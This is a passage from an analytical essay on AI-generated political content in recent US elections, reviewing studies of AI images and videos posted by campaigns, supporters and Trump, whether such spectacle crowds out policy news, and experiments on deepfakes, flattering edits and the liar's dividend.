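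A simpler analysis in the same study pointed slightly the other way, with scores about 6 percent higher in states that require labels and 15 percent higher in states that prohibit deceptive AI content. Perhaps states where campaigns already use more AI are more likely to pass such laws. Together, the estimates don't show that the laws reduced AI use, though most of the laws weren't meant to reduce it in general.

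### Images that ordinary users share

Supporters make and share much of the material that voters see. In *Synthetic Politics*, Zhiyi Chen and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, to detect AI-generated images in X posts about the 2024 presidential election. They found that about 12 percent of the images were AI-generated, twice the share that Gueorguieva and colleagues detected in candidates' own images.

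This figure is uncertain for the same reason as the one for campaign pictures. In a check of 2,000 images, Chen and colleagues found that the model wrongly flagged 6.5 percent and missed 1.6 percent. If these are the rates for ordinary images and AI images respectively, and $p$ is the true share of AI images, then

$$0.984\,p + 0.065\,(1-p) = 0.12,$$

which gives $p \approx 0.06$. The true share could therefore be about half the reported one. When AI images are a small minority, even a fairly good detector produces many false alarms.

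About 10 percent of users shared 80 percent of the AI images. Accounts that shared many AI images and got many reposts were more likely to lean right, pay for X's premium service and show signs of automation. Replies to their AI images were more positive and less toxic than replies to their other images.

The friendly replies suggest that these accounts were mostly reaching people who agreed with them. If so, the number of images overstates the content's reach, because the same sympathetic people may have seen dozens of them. Those viewers were also unlikely to punish their own side for a poor record, with or without AI images. But the replies don't show how many undecided voters saw the images and didn't respond.

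Ho-Chun Herbert Chang and colleagues (2025), in *The Meme is the Message*, used image-recognition software and language models to sort 239,526 Instagram images from the 2024 presidential campaign. Whether an image was a meme, meaning a joke in a familiar format that people copy and adapt, predicted likes and comments better than whether AI had made it. They also found that Democrats used AI images more to support their own side, and Republicans more to attack the other.

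This is a correlation, and popular accounts may simply post more memes. If it reflects what audiences want, AI's main contribution is to make political jokes cheaper and faster to produce. A politician with a good joke and ordinary photo-editing software could have done as well in 2024, though probably not as often. The finding is less informative about 2026, because video tools have improved greatly since 2024 and the spectacle that draws most attention is now often video.

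### Politicians' own accounts

The advertising totals exclude free posts by famous politicians. Trump's jet video cost nothing to air, so Wesleyan's figure would have excluded it even if he had posted it during the midterm campaign. PolitiFact's 2025 tally includes Trump's free AI posts but doesn't cover leading Democrats.

Democratic examples are easy to find. *Campaigns Make Use of AI in Attacks* (Caldwell, 2026) describes a largely AI-generated campaign video in which the New Jersey congressman Josh Gottheimer fights Trump in a boxing ring, and the narrator says Gottheimer has been fighting for people all his life. The video glorifies Gottheimer much as a video of Trump in a fighter jet glorifies Trump, and a fair count would treat them alike. But such examples can't show which party's leaders post more spectacle, because reporters tend to write about the most striking posts, and Trump's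 get more coverage than a congressman's.

### From content to viewers

The most famous AI ad of the midterms shows that an ad can be a small part of production and still reach many people. Citizens for Sanity, a conservative group, published a parody of "My Favorite Things" in which an AI version of Talarico wears a dress and sings about transgender children. Wesleyan would count it as one ad among 220. The group paid a six-figure sum for the campaign, according to the Washington Examiner, which is less than 1 percent of the AI ad spending that Wesleyan had found by October. Yet *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) reported that people viewed the ad millions of times online. News coverage must have brought it to others who never saw the original.

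Six million views might come from six million people who each watched once, or from 600,000 enthusiasts who watched ten times each. Some viewers would have lived outside Texas and could not have voted in the race. To judge how the ad affected Texas voters, researchers would need to know how many of them saw it, how often, and how many of those viewers were undecided.

Social media companies hold much of this information. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, requires election advertisers to say when they have altered content with AI and keeps those ads in a public archive. Google collects similar information. But Gueorguieva and colleagues explain that researchers can't automatically search either company's archive for AI-altered ads, so earlier studies relied on small samples collected by hand.

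Unpaid posts have no equivalent archive. Gueorguieva and colleagues collected candidates' X posts through an outside data service and had to guess from the images which were AI-made. They argue that platforms should pool what they know about AI use in a central collection open to journalists, researchers and regulators. That would help measure how much AI content is produced, but measuring exposure would also require the companies to release how many different people saw each item.

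Surveys can fill part of the gap, as YouGov's did for the jet video, though respondents may misremember or confuse one AI video with another. The jet video was also already famous when YouGov asked about it, so the result can't be used to estimate how many people see a typical AI video.

Watching even a very popular video takes up little of the average voter's time. The Talarico parody lasts about 15 seconds, so five million complete viewings would total roughly 21,000 hours, or about four seconds for each person in an electorate of 18 million. That is too little to displace a report on hospital closures. Spectacle could do so only if it filled feeds day after day, or if it led journalists and voters to spend much longer discussing a video than watching it.

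## Does AI-generated spectacle push policy out of the news and out of voters' minds?

No published study appears to have tested directly whether news coverage of policy issues such as prices or hospitals falls after a politician posts an AI video, or whether people then search for those issues less or name them less often in polls. Gueorguieva and colleagues, who reviewed the field in November 2026, found that earlier work on AI content in elections dealt mainly with voters who ask chatbots for information and with AI material on social media and television. The available evidence consists of one closely related study, a few episodes that commentators have called diversions, and monthly polling.

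### Unusual posts during the Epstein dispute

Jeffrey Epstein was a financier and convicted sex offender who died in jail in 2019 while awaiting trial for sex trafficking. In 2025 Democrats and some Republicans pressed the Trump administration to release the government's files on him. In *Distracting from the Epstein files*, Peterson (2025) asked whether Trump posts differently when a scandal intensifies or keeps up an "always-on circus" regardless of the news.

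Peterson converted each Truth Social post into numbers that represent its meaning, then measured how much each day's posts differed from those of the previous week. He compared this novelty score with how often Fox News mentioned Epstein over 256 days between October 2024 and October 2025. When Fox mentioned Epstein about seven more times a day (one standard deviation), novelty rose by 0.28 standard deviations over that day and the next three. Coverage on CNN and MSNBC had no detectable relationship with novelty.

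Peterson also tested whether unusual posts came before changes in Epstein coverage over the following three days, to check that the posts weren't causing the coverage. The estimate was −0.042, with a standard error of 0.071. If the posts had successfully diverted Fox, the estimate should have been clearly negative, so this is very weak evidence that they didn't reduce coverage. But the test wasn't designed to measure diversion, and Peterson calls the effect on coverage and opinion the critical unanswered question.

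Novelty is also a loose measure of changing the subject. An angry post about the Epstein "hoax" would count as novel if Trump had been writing about tariffs all week. The software analyzes only text, so it would barely register a video posted without a caption and misses much of the AI-generated spectacle.

### The video of Obama's arrest

In July 2025 the Justice Department concluded that Epstein had killed himself and kept no "client list", which infuriated many Trump supporters. On 18 July Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, released a report accusing Barack Obama and his officials of treason over their handling of intelligence on Russia and the 2016 election. Two days later Trump posted a video that opens with real clips of Democrats saying that "no one is above the law", then shows AI footage of FBI agents handcuffing Obama in the Oval Office. According to DW's *Why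 does Donald Trump keep sharing AI fakes?* (2025), the video came from a TikTok account with about 8,000 followers, and Trump passed it on to 10.5 million. PolitiFact reports that about an hour later he posted another video, of men in suits standing handcuffed in front of the Capitol.

When reporters asked Trump on 22 July about plans to interview Epstein's former girlfriend, Ghislaine Maxwell, he instead accused Obama of treason. DW reported that Obama's office called this "a weak attempt at distraction". In the Bloomberg column *Trump's Obama Deepfake Is a Distraction*, Henderson (2025) took the same view of the video.

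Trump told his supporters not to "waste time" on the Epstein files, so he clearly wanted people to stop talking about Epstein, but that doesn't establish why he posted this video. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told DW that such posts are "rage bait", meant to delight supporters by upsetting opponents. Trump has also posted plenty of them in quieter weeks.

In *Fox News has mentioned Obama over 3 times more than Epstein* (2025), the liberal watchdog Media Matters counted the network's mentions of both men.

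| July 2025 | Mentions of Epstein | Mentions of Obama |
|---|---|---|
| 18 (Gabbard's report) | 23 | 54 |
| 19 | 16 | 57 |
| 20 (video posted) | 47 | 72 |
| 21 | 2 | 117 |
| 22 (treason accusation) | 36 | 121 |

Fox was already mentioning Obama more than Epstein before the video appeared. Its mentions of Epstein nearly stopped the day after the video, then recovered. Between the two days before the video and the two days after, mentions of Obama more than doubled, from 111 to 238, while mentions of Epstein barely changed, from 39 to 38. If 20 July counts as a "before" day, Epstein's daily average fell by a third. Five days of data are too few to support a firm conclusion either way, and Gabbard's report would confound the comparison anyway.

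Other networks kept covering Epstein. From 18 July to noon on 23 July, Fox mentioned him 127 times, the conservative channel Newsmax 707 times, CNN 1,400 times and MSNBC 1,886 times. Every newsroom had seen the video, so it doesn't explain why Fox covered the story so little.

Public interest in the Epstein case fell over the summer. The Independent's *Epstein story has become a 'nothingburger,' data expert says* reports that Google searches for Epstein were down 89 percent by 11 August from three weeks earlier, and that only one respondent in a CNN poll named the case as the country's top issue. But the comparison starts on 21 July, close to the height of the story, and interest in scandals tends to fade anyway. Other subjects had also entered the news, including tariffs and a planned meeting with Vladimir Putin. Media Matters' *Fox has devoted over 7 times more coverage to Sweeney* found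 that, in the period it covered, Fox spent 4 hours and 50 minutes on a jeans advertisement starring the actress Sydney Sweeney and 40 minutes on Epstein. No presidential AI video prompted that difference in coverage.

Searches for Epstein also rebounded, reaching their highest level ever after the Justice Department released millions more documents on 30 January 2026, according to Raw Story's *'It's not going away'*. They collapsed at the end of February, when the United States began bombing Iran, according to IBTimes UK's *Epstein Files Interest Crashes 95% as War Escalation Dominates Global Attention*. This is the clearest case of crowding out in the affair, and a real war caused it. The timing does not prove a motive, though. The economics blog post *How Would One Detect Wag the Dog?* (Econbrowser, 2025) noted that American naval deployments to the Caribbean had risen after earlier spikes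 in Epstein searches, but warned against treating that sequence as proof of a cause.

Voters continued to disapprove of Trump's handling of the files as their interest faded. Quinnipiac University (2025) found that 63 percent disapproved of the administration's handling on 16 July and 67 percent on 27 August. UMass Amherst's *Views of President Trump, Approval & Issues* (2025) found that 70 percent thought at the end of July that Trump had not handled the matter well. YouGov reported that net approval of his handling among Republicans (the share approving minus the share disapproving) fell from +21 to +7 within a week that summer. His overall approval slipped only from 45 to 44 percent between July and August in the CNN analyst Harry Enten's average. The weighted-average model would produce this pattern if voters rated Trump very badly on the issue but gave it very little weight. We don't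 know whether they ever gave it more weight, since there is no earlier poll to compare with CNN's.

### Sombreros and the shutdown

On 29 September 2025 Trump met the leaders of Congress to discuss government funding, which was about to run out. That evening he posted an AI video that put a sombrero and moustache on Hakeem Jeffries and made Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, appear to say things he hadn't said. He posted another the next day. The shutdown began on 1 October and lasted 43 days. Democrats called the videos racist, while Trump's allies laughed, according to NBC News' *On Truth Social, Trump has embraced AI media to attack foes*.

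The videos don't seem to have been an attempt to hide the shutdown, because the administration used them in the fight over it. Vice President JD Vance joked in the White House briefing room that the sombrero memes would stop if Jeffries helped to reopen the government. If the videos displaced anything, it was probably coverage of the substance of the dispute. Democrats wanted to extend health insurance subsidies that were due to expire, and journalists could have spent less time asking whether a sombrero was racist and more time explaining what would happen to premiums. To measure this effect, researchers would have to count how many shutdown stories mentioned the subsidies before and after each post.

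The polls from those weeks don't suggest that Trump gained much. National surveys generally found more Americans blaming him and congressional Republicans for the shutdown than blaming Democrats. Gallup's monthly *Most Important Problem* survey asks Americans to name the country's biggest problem in their own words. The share naming something economic rose from 24 percent in October to 30 in November and 35 in December, while the share naming the government or poor leadership stayed almost level, at 28, 27 and 26 percent (Gallup, 2026). These figures give no sign that the videos lowered either share, though both might have been higher without them.

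### The surge before the midterms

Trump's use of AI images jumped in May 2026. On 9 May he posted several within about 15 minutes, including images showing Iran's navy at the bottom of the ocean and the Illinois governor JB Pritzker surrounded by fast food. A *Financial Times* count republished by The Irish Times (2026) found 57 AI posts in the first three weeks of May, against eight in all of April. He was posting about 19 times a day in total, so only about one post in seven was recognisably AI-made.

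By June commentators were linking the surge to the elections. In AFP's *'Strategic distraction?' Trump ramps up AI memes ahead of midterms* (2026), Nora Benavidez of the advocacy group Free Press says Trump hopes that people busy debating his likeness to Christ won't have the energy to challenge a war or rising petrol prices. Walter Scheirer of the University of Notre Dame takes nearly the opposite view, that the images are meant to draw attention to initiatives Trump thinks are successful.

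Scheirer's account fits the naval pictures better. Trump was fighting an unpopular war with Iran, and someone trying to distract voters from it would not post pictures of its burning ships. The images may still mislead by showing triumph and leaving out the war's toll, but that changes how people see the war instead of hiding it. The alien in chains that Trump posted the same month is a more plausible example of pure distraction.

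There is little direct evidence of intent. The White House didn't answer AFP, and told the *Financial Times* that Truth Social lets Trump speak "directly and authentically" to the public. Neither news organisation could establish how many of the posts he writes or publishes himself. *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (Huamani, 2026) reported that officials had already promised in January to post more memes. That sounds more like a standing style than a response to one bad week, although it doesn't explain why the number rose sevenfold in May.

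Economic worries grew during the surge. The share of Americans naming inflation as the top problem rose from 11 percent in April to 15 percent in May, and was 14 percent in June. In May, 76 percent said economic conditions were getting worse, and Gallup (2026) found economic confidence at its lowest in nearly four years. People see petrol prices for themselves, and 10 percent of Republicans named them as the top problem, compared with 3 percent of Democrats, even though Republicans are far more likely to follow Trump's feed.

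Mentions of war in the Middle East fell from 8 percent in April to 5 percent in May and 3 percent in July. Benavidez's account would predict this drop, but events in the war itself could easily have caused it.

### Did the economy drop off the public agenda?

The table shows the percentage of Americans who named any economic problem in each of Gallup's monthly surveys.

| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
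|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 34 | 30 | 30 | 36 | 36 | 36 | 33 | 41 | 44 | 43 | 33 | 34 |
| 2025 | 33 | 34 | 38 | 39 | 35 | 33 | 27 | 34 | 24 | 24 | 30 | 35 |
| 2026 | 28 | 25 | 32 | 32 | 37 | 36 | 28 | 38 | 31 | | | |

The average was 36 percent in 2024 and 32 percent in both 2025 and the first nine months of 2026. In 2018, the midterm year of Trump's first term, it was 16 percent. The economy became slightly less prominent after Trump returned to office, but it remained far more prominent than in 2018.

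Enten drew a more dramatic conclusion from the 24 percent of autumn 2025, The Daily Beast reported. He compared it with the 43 percent of October 2024 and saw a drop across all political groups, which could help a president whose net rating on the economy was minus 19. But 10 points of the drop from 43 to 24 percent had already happened by Gallup's November 2024 survey, right after the end of a presidential campaign full of talk about prices. Most of the rest came between the August and September 2025 surveys, when Trump was posting AI content unusually often. NBC News found that about half of his AI posts since returning to office dated from those two months.

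Mentions of the economy in Gallup's polls fell by ten points during the 2025 surge of AI posts and rose by five during the larger surge of 2026. The fall fits the idea that spectacle pushes policy out of voters' minds, but the rise does not. Gallup interviews roughly a thousand people a month, so movements of four or five points can be noise, and the jump from 28 to 38 and back to 31 in the summer of 2026 probably includes a lot of noise. Gallup also lets people name several problems, so someone newly worried about immigration can still mention prices. Mentions of the economy would therefore fall less than attention to it.

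Government and poor leadership topped Gallup's list of the nation's problems through most of 2026, named by 25 to 30 percent of respondents each month from March to September. Concern among Democrats was near its record high in February, according to Gallup's *Government Still Leads as Nation's Top Problem*. Some people who named the government were presumably judging its results, while others may have been thinking of the president's conduct, including his memes. If spectacle leads people to name the government instead of prices as the top problem, they could be just as ready to punish the government.

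### What the campaign ads were about

Politicians can't push paid advertising out of the news environment, because their opponents buy the time. Wesleyan Media Project's *Discussion of Government Ethics Peaks in 2026, Driven by Pro-Democratic Advertising* (2026) compared television ads for Congress from 7 September to 11 October in every election year since 2012, and found that mentions of government ethics reached a record in 2026.

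| Share of ad airings mentioning government ethics | 2016 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, all ads | 14.5% | 4.1% | 23.6% |
| House, pro-Democratic | 17.0% | 4.7% | 27.6% |
| House, pro-Republican | 11.0% | 3.3% | 18.5% |
| Senate, all ads | 15.1% | 2.2% | 16.2% |
| Senate, pro-Democratic | 17.6% | 2.0% | 30.4% |
| Senate, pro-Republican | 12.7% | 2.1% | 5.6% |

The 2026 House figures may change because software classified the ads by their audio alone, but the overall House share is far enough above its 2016 high that it would remain a record even with a fair amount of error. The Senate record is less secure because the overall share exceeded its 2016 high by only about one point. Before 2026, the two parties usually raised the subject about equally often, and a gap as wide as 30 percent to 6 percent is new. In August, the project had also reported that Democrats were focusing more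 on the cost of living in House races.

Voters who watched television in a contested state therefore heard more about the conduct of government than in any recent campaign, while Trump's feed was full of AI images. This counts against the idea that spectacle keeps such subjects from reaching voters. Ads are weaker evidence of voters' priorities, because campaigns choose them with little say from viewers. An ad about ethics may also be an attack on one candidate's finances that doesn't mention the government's record.

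### Does scarce attention protect voters?

The communication researchers Simon and Altay (2025) argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that AI has had much less effect on elections than people feared. AI content must reach people and hold their attention before it can do harm, and they call this the "main bottleneck". Voters already get more messages during a campaign than they can take in, so another image adds little. People who wanted low-quality material could also find plenty of it online before generative AI existed.

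They also consider a claim close to the worry about spectacle, that AI could flood the information environment and degrade public debate without changing anyone's mind. They reject it because most people rely on a few news sources they trust, those sources have used AI with restraint, and misleading content from elsewhere mostly goes unseen. They acknowledge that AI content might matter more where few other messages circulate, as in an obscure local race.

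Simon and Altay cite an experiment in which Minali Aggarwal and colleagues showed about 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect on their behaviour. This is strong evidence that repetition alone achieves little, but strangers placed the ads, and the researchers measured turnout, not which issues were on people's minds.

The argument holds up well for mass-produced images from anonymous supporters, which will probably reach only people who already like the candidate, if anyone. It is weaker for a president's posts, because trusted news sources carry those. Peterson points out that Truth Social has a small, mostly Republican audience, and that posts there reach the wider public mainly when journalists report them. A BBC viewer who would never open the app can still see the Obama video on the evening news, with a presenter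 explaining that it is fake. No newsroom has misused AI in that case, so the restraint that Simon and Altay describe offers no protection.

Simon and Altay accept that politicians help set the agenda, but say the public and the media also influence politicians. Scarce attention is part of the problem here, because the few items that get noticed take time from something else.

Editors decide how much time a post gets, whether ten seconds or an hour. They can also include the news it supposedly hides in their report about the post, and they often do. AFP covered the memes of 2026 alongside Trump's falling approval, inflation and the war. DW, reporting on the treason accusation, added that Trump was avoiding questions about Maxwell. Someone who clicked on either story for the spectacle would have learned about the problem it was supposedly hiding.

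### Mockery that carries information

Some spectacle is itself about a government's record. A video of a president playing golf on a mountain of unpaid bills is crude, but viewers may think about the bills. Chang and colleagues studied Instagram images from the 2024 campaign and found that each side's political memes focused on different topics, largely the issues its party is known for. The most prolific meme-makers were left-leaning outlets outside the traditional press. AI-generated memes drew extra likes and comments, so the format people respond to most can also carry a political subject.

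Chang and colleagues also mention memes about the Canadian prime minister Justin Trudeau in the 2019 election, many of which used old photographs of him in blackface or mocked his position on climate change. Voters could legitimately judge him on both. But an experiment with those memes found only marginal effects, so we shouldn't expect them to teach voters much either.

Matthew Baum argued that the drama of talk shows can bring politics to people who avoid the news. His argument applies to spectacle from both a government and its opponents, but the possible benefit probably depends on who is posting. Opponents have good reason to joke about a government's failures, whereas the government's own spectacle mostly shows victories or ridicules its critics. Trump's images of the Iran war, for example, portray America as winning to viewers who learn about the war from them.

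### How to test it

A researcher could combine Peterson's daily data with a direct measure of coverage. The outcome, $C_t$, would be the percentage of the day's news that deals with the government's record on subjects such as prices, health and corruption. The model would then be

$$C_t = \alpha + \sum_{j=1}^{7}\beta_j A_{t-j} + \sum_{j=1}^{7}\gamma_j P_{t-j} + \sum_{j=0}^{7}\delta_j B_{t-j} + \sum_{j=1}^{7}\phi_j C_{t-j} + \text{calendar terms} + \varepsilon_t$$

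where $A$ is the number of AI posts by a politician, $P$ is the number of the same politician's other posts, and $B$ is the amount of bad news. The $\phi$ terms allow for the tendency of stories to run for several days. If AI posts crowd out coverage of performance, the $\beta$ values should add up to a negative number. If AI adds something to ordinary provocation, that number should also be clearly lower than the sum of the $\gamma$ values. Should the two be equal, the problem is the politician's posting in general, and the AI makes no difference.

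Politicians may post more when the news is bad, as in the studies of the Mueller tweets, so the control for bad news matters most. Researchers have to measure bad news with something other than news coverage, such as inflation figures that exceed forecasts, court rulings or releases of documents. If they counted critical stories, they would be controlling for coverage that the posts might have suppressed.

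The test would need a lot of data. Suppose, using invented figures, that each AI post cuts the next day's performance coverage by 0.3 percentage points, that coverage varies by about 6 points a day for reasons outside the model, and that the daily number of AI posts varies by about 2. A study would then need around 780 days to have a good chance of finding the effect. With Peterson's 256 days, it would reliably find only effects of about half a point or more per post. Including other politicians from both parties who post AI memes would add data and show whether Trump is a special case.

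Researchers can control only for the bad news they think to measure, so it would be better to use an outside influence on posting, like Trump's golf days. The Irish Times reports that Trump's assistant Natalie Harp often brings him drafts of posts, so if he posts less when she is away, her absences might be another such influence. The release of a new AI tool might also work, because it makes AI videos easier to produce from a date that no politician chooses. But OpenAI's video generator Sora 2, which TIME mentions as one of the tools behind the growth in AI media, came out on 30 September 2025, the day before the shutdown began, so its effect can't be separated from the shutdown's.

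A daily model would also miss any constant effect, because it compares one day with the next. A politician who posts spectacle at the same rate every day might permanently reduce coverage of everything else. News organisations could test for this with an experiment like the one King and colleagues ran. In randomly chosen weeks, newsrooms would report politicians' AI posts as usual, and in the other weeks they would leave out any post that didn't announce a policy. Researchers could then see what newsrooms covered instead. They could also ask a new sample of readers each day an open question about the country's problems, to see whether the answers changed too.

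## What does AI-generated political content do to the people who see it?

Experiments can show how a single video affects the people who watch it, because researchers randomly assign who sees what. News counts and polls can't show this. Most experiments so far have tested deepfakes that make a politician appear to say something damaging, rather than spectacle such as a video with a crown and a fighter jet. The results are still relevant to spectacle because many viewers didn't believe the deepfakes.

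### Damage from clips that viewers doubt

In spring 2023, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler showed 802 Austrian adults one of four versions of a Facebook post about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission (*Beyond Credibility*, 2025). One group saw a real clip in which she talks about Christian values in Europe. A second group saw the same clip under a caption falsely claiming that she welcomed only Christian refugees from Ukraine. A third saw a version with audio from her other interviews cut in to support the false claim. The fourth saw a deepfake, made with an app and a voice imitator, in which she says that Christian refugees are particularly welcome.

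People found the deepfake much less credible than the real clip, rating it about 2.7 against 3.8 on a seven-point scale. (The paper prints 2.37 for the deepfake, but its comparisons between groups are only consistent with 2.73.) Even so, people who saw the deepfake rated von der Leyen's integrity lower than those who saw the real clip, at 3.54 against 4.06. That gap is 0.3 standard deviations, so a random viewer of the deepfake would rate her below a random viewer of the real clip about 58 percent of the time. The true gap could be anywhere from almost zero to nearly one point. The other two versions did not detectably lower her ratings.

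Viewers of the deepfake were also more likely to think that she favoured Christian refugees (4.01 against 3.47), and the re-cut clip had at least as large an effect (4.25). So people can doubt a video and still be influenced by its claim.

But these are averages, and the people who doubted the deepfake may not be the people who rated her lower. If a quarter of viewers believed it and each took two points off her rating, the average would fall by half a point even if no doubter changed their rating. In an extra analysis, Weikmann and colleagues found that credibility ratings didn't explain who came to hold the false belief, but they don't report a similar analysis for her reputation.

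A larger experiment helps with this problem because it changed how much people doubted the clip. Michael Hameleers and three colleagues questioned more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands three times within a week in 2021, and published the results in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). Americans saw either a real speech by Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic Speaker of the House, or a fake one in which she sympathised with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. Dutch participants saw either a real speech by Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, or a fake one that made him an anti-immigrant extremist.

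Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports that viewers in both countries found the fakes far less believable than the real speeches, yet thought worse of the politicians after watching the fakes. A fact-check shown to some viewers straight after the clip made them believe it even less but did not improve the politician's reputation. If the damage had come only from viewers who believed the clip, correcting some of them should have repaired some of the damage. Petrova gives no effect sizes, so it's hard to say how large a repair the experiment could have missed.

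By contrast, *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) found that journalists' fact-checks reduced the harm from fake videos. In its experiment with 2,085 people, the videos damaged a politician's reputation by suggesting a scandal over sex, corruption or prejudice. The politician was fictitious, which may explain the difference. Viewers who have never heard of a politician have only the video and the correction to go on, while viewers of the Pelosi clip already have feelings about her that the video can stir up.

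The Pelosi and Buma clips hurt the politicians most among their own supporters. Opponents' ratings of them hardly changed, mostly because they were already about as low as they could go. The clips did not change viewers' wider political views or make the American viewers more sympathetic to the riot.

AI-generated content can lead voters to mark a politician down for words the politician never said. If that happens often, election results will depend less on what governments did, even if no voter is distracted from issues such as prices and hospitals.

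### Is AI video worse than older methods?

AI-generated political content probably affects people about as much as other fake news does, at least when the aim is to deceive. PoliSciData's *Deepfakes Fool Voters* summarises an experiment in which Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger showed 5,750 Americans fake scandals as deepfake videos, audio recordings or text headlines. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports that the deepfakes convinced more than 40 percent of people that the scandals were real, but the other formats did equally well. The videos lowered opinions of their targets about as much as other fake news and ordinary negative campaign ads did. Dan's text-only fakes did no detectable harm, however, so researchers don't fully agree.

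Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Beyond textual disinformation*, showed 982 Americans fake news reports on two subjects, using text, AI-generated still images or real videos taken out of context. The format made no difference to how credible people found the story about the disappearance of flight MH370 in 2014, but for Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the out-of-context video was more credible than either the text or the AI image. One likely reason is that there is plenty of real footage of the war, so a mislabelled clip looks like the evidence people expect to see. The emotions people reported did not differ by format for either subject. This is a small piece of evidence against the idea that AI images have special emotional power, although the study tested fake news reports rather than political spectacle.

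Most viewers can't spot fakes made with newer tools. Amacher, Banner and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, asked 632 Americans how they would vote on an invented ballot measure about housing assistance. Each then watched one of four videos, real or AI-generated and for or against the measure, and answered again. Only 16.4 percent of those who saw an AI video identified it as a deepfake, while 58.7 percent thought it was real. Across all the videos, 19.3 percent of guesses were "deepfake". If about half the participants saw each kind, roughly 22 percent of those who watched a real video called it fake, a larger share than correctly identified an AI video.

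The study by Amacher and colleagues can't support its conclusion that deepfakes influenced opinions "just as effectively as real media". Every group watched a video, so there is no way to tell whether either kind persuaded anyone. The study also measured the size of each opinion change but ignored its direction. If a video had no effect, but on being asked again one person happened to move from 4 to 5 and another from 5 to 4, the average change would be zero but the average absolute change would be 1. Two videos that persuaded nobody would therefore have looked equally influential. The finding about detection doesn't have this problem.

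### Clips that flatter

The experiment closest to political spectacle didn't use AI. In June 2024, Munger and Li, in *Thirst Traps and Quick Cuts*, tested TikTok "edits", short videos that fans make by cutting clips of a famous person to dramatic music. Some edits present a politician as sexually attractive, and others, which the researchers called "badass", present a politician as tough and intimidating. Munger told PsyPost that it would be meaningless to call such a video true or false.

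*TikTok "edits" can reshape how voters see politicians, study suggests* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment with a final sample of 2,303 American adults. A control group watched edits of celebrities such as the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo, and the rest saw one edit each of Donald Trump, Joe Biden and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The edit presenting Trump as tough raised his favourability by 3.1 points on a 100-point scale, and the one presenting him as attractive raised it by 2.2 points. Biden's edits made people find him better looking but did not make them like him more. The effects were fairly similar across party lines.

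Three points is a large gain for Trump from a few seconds of video. But everyone in the treatment group saw Trump and Biden together, so some of the gain may have come from the contrast. The researchers also picked the most popular edits they could find, and judged that Trump's were better made. The study measured opinions straight after the videos, so it doesn't show how long the gain lasted. If the effect holds up, a politician can gain support from a video that makes no claims, and the AI tools of 2026 let campaigns make such videos in bulk.

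### The liar's dividend

Fakes can also help politicians who have done something wrong. When voters know that convincing fakes exist, a politician can dismiss real evidence as fake and keep some of the support they would otherwise have lost. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the liar's dividend. Trump probably tried to benefit in this way in 2025. According to a September 2025 Associated Press headline cited in *CivicBench* (2026), a paper on detecting AI political video, he said that a video of items being thrown from the White House was AI after his team had indicated that it was real.

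Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether such denials work in five experiments with 15,287 American adults. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. None of the four held or was seeking office. Some participants then read a statement, written by the researchers, in which the politician called the story fake and either stressed how hard it has become to know what is true or blamed opponents. The comparison group read no response from the politician.

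The table shows by how many standard deviations each denial raised support for the politician in the two experiments that used both text and video.

| Version of the denial | Text, Feb 2021 | Text, Nov 2022 | Video, Feb 2021 | Video, Nov 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nobody knows what is true" | 0.19 | 0.24 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| "My opponents are behind this" | 0.15 | 0.21 | no clear effect | 0.14 |

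The denials worked well against a written report. In the first experiment, 44 percent of people who read about the scandal without a reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who also read a denial. Even people from the other party became slightly less opposed.

The denials mostly failed against video, which is reassuring if it's still true. The difference may partly reflect wording, because a politician shown on video had to claim that the video was a deepfake, while one in a written report only had to say that the story was false. AI video was also still crude in November 2022, and the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 percent to 8 percent between the two experiments. The viewers in 2026 who took real videos for fakes might find a denial easier to accept.

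It is less clear how much of the dividend comes from AI. In another of the experiments, Schiff and colleagues compared the claim of fakery with an apology and with a flat denial that didn't mention misinformation. Claiming fakery beat apologising by 0.10 standard deviations but beat the flat denial by only 0.06, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Politicians have always been able to lie about a scandal, and the experiments don't show that blaming fake news gains them much more than a flat denial.

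It is also unclear why the denials work. In the last experiment, which used a clearly worded question, they lowered belief that the politician "really said" the words from 44 percent to about 35, but three earlier experiments had found no clear change. Some people may like a politician who fights back. Denials didn't reduce trust in the media compared with silence. Hameleers and Franziska Marquart found something similar in a separate experiment, in which 788 people completed the second round. Falsely calling a real video misinformation lowered its credibility for three days but did not change what people thought about the policy it discussed.

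The liar's dividend threatens accountability more directly than distraction does. Distraction reduces the number of voters who notice a government's failure, whereas a successful denial makes voters who did notice less likely to vote against the government. A government could in principle do both by posting enough fakes to make its own denials more believable, but nobody seems to have tested whether seeing more AI content has this effect.

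### Why a conversation may work differently

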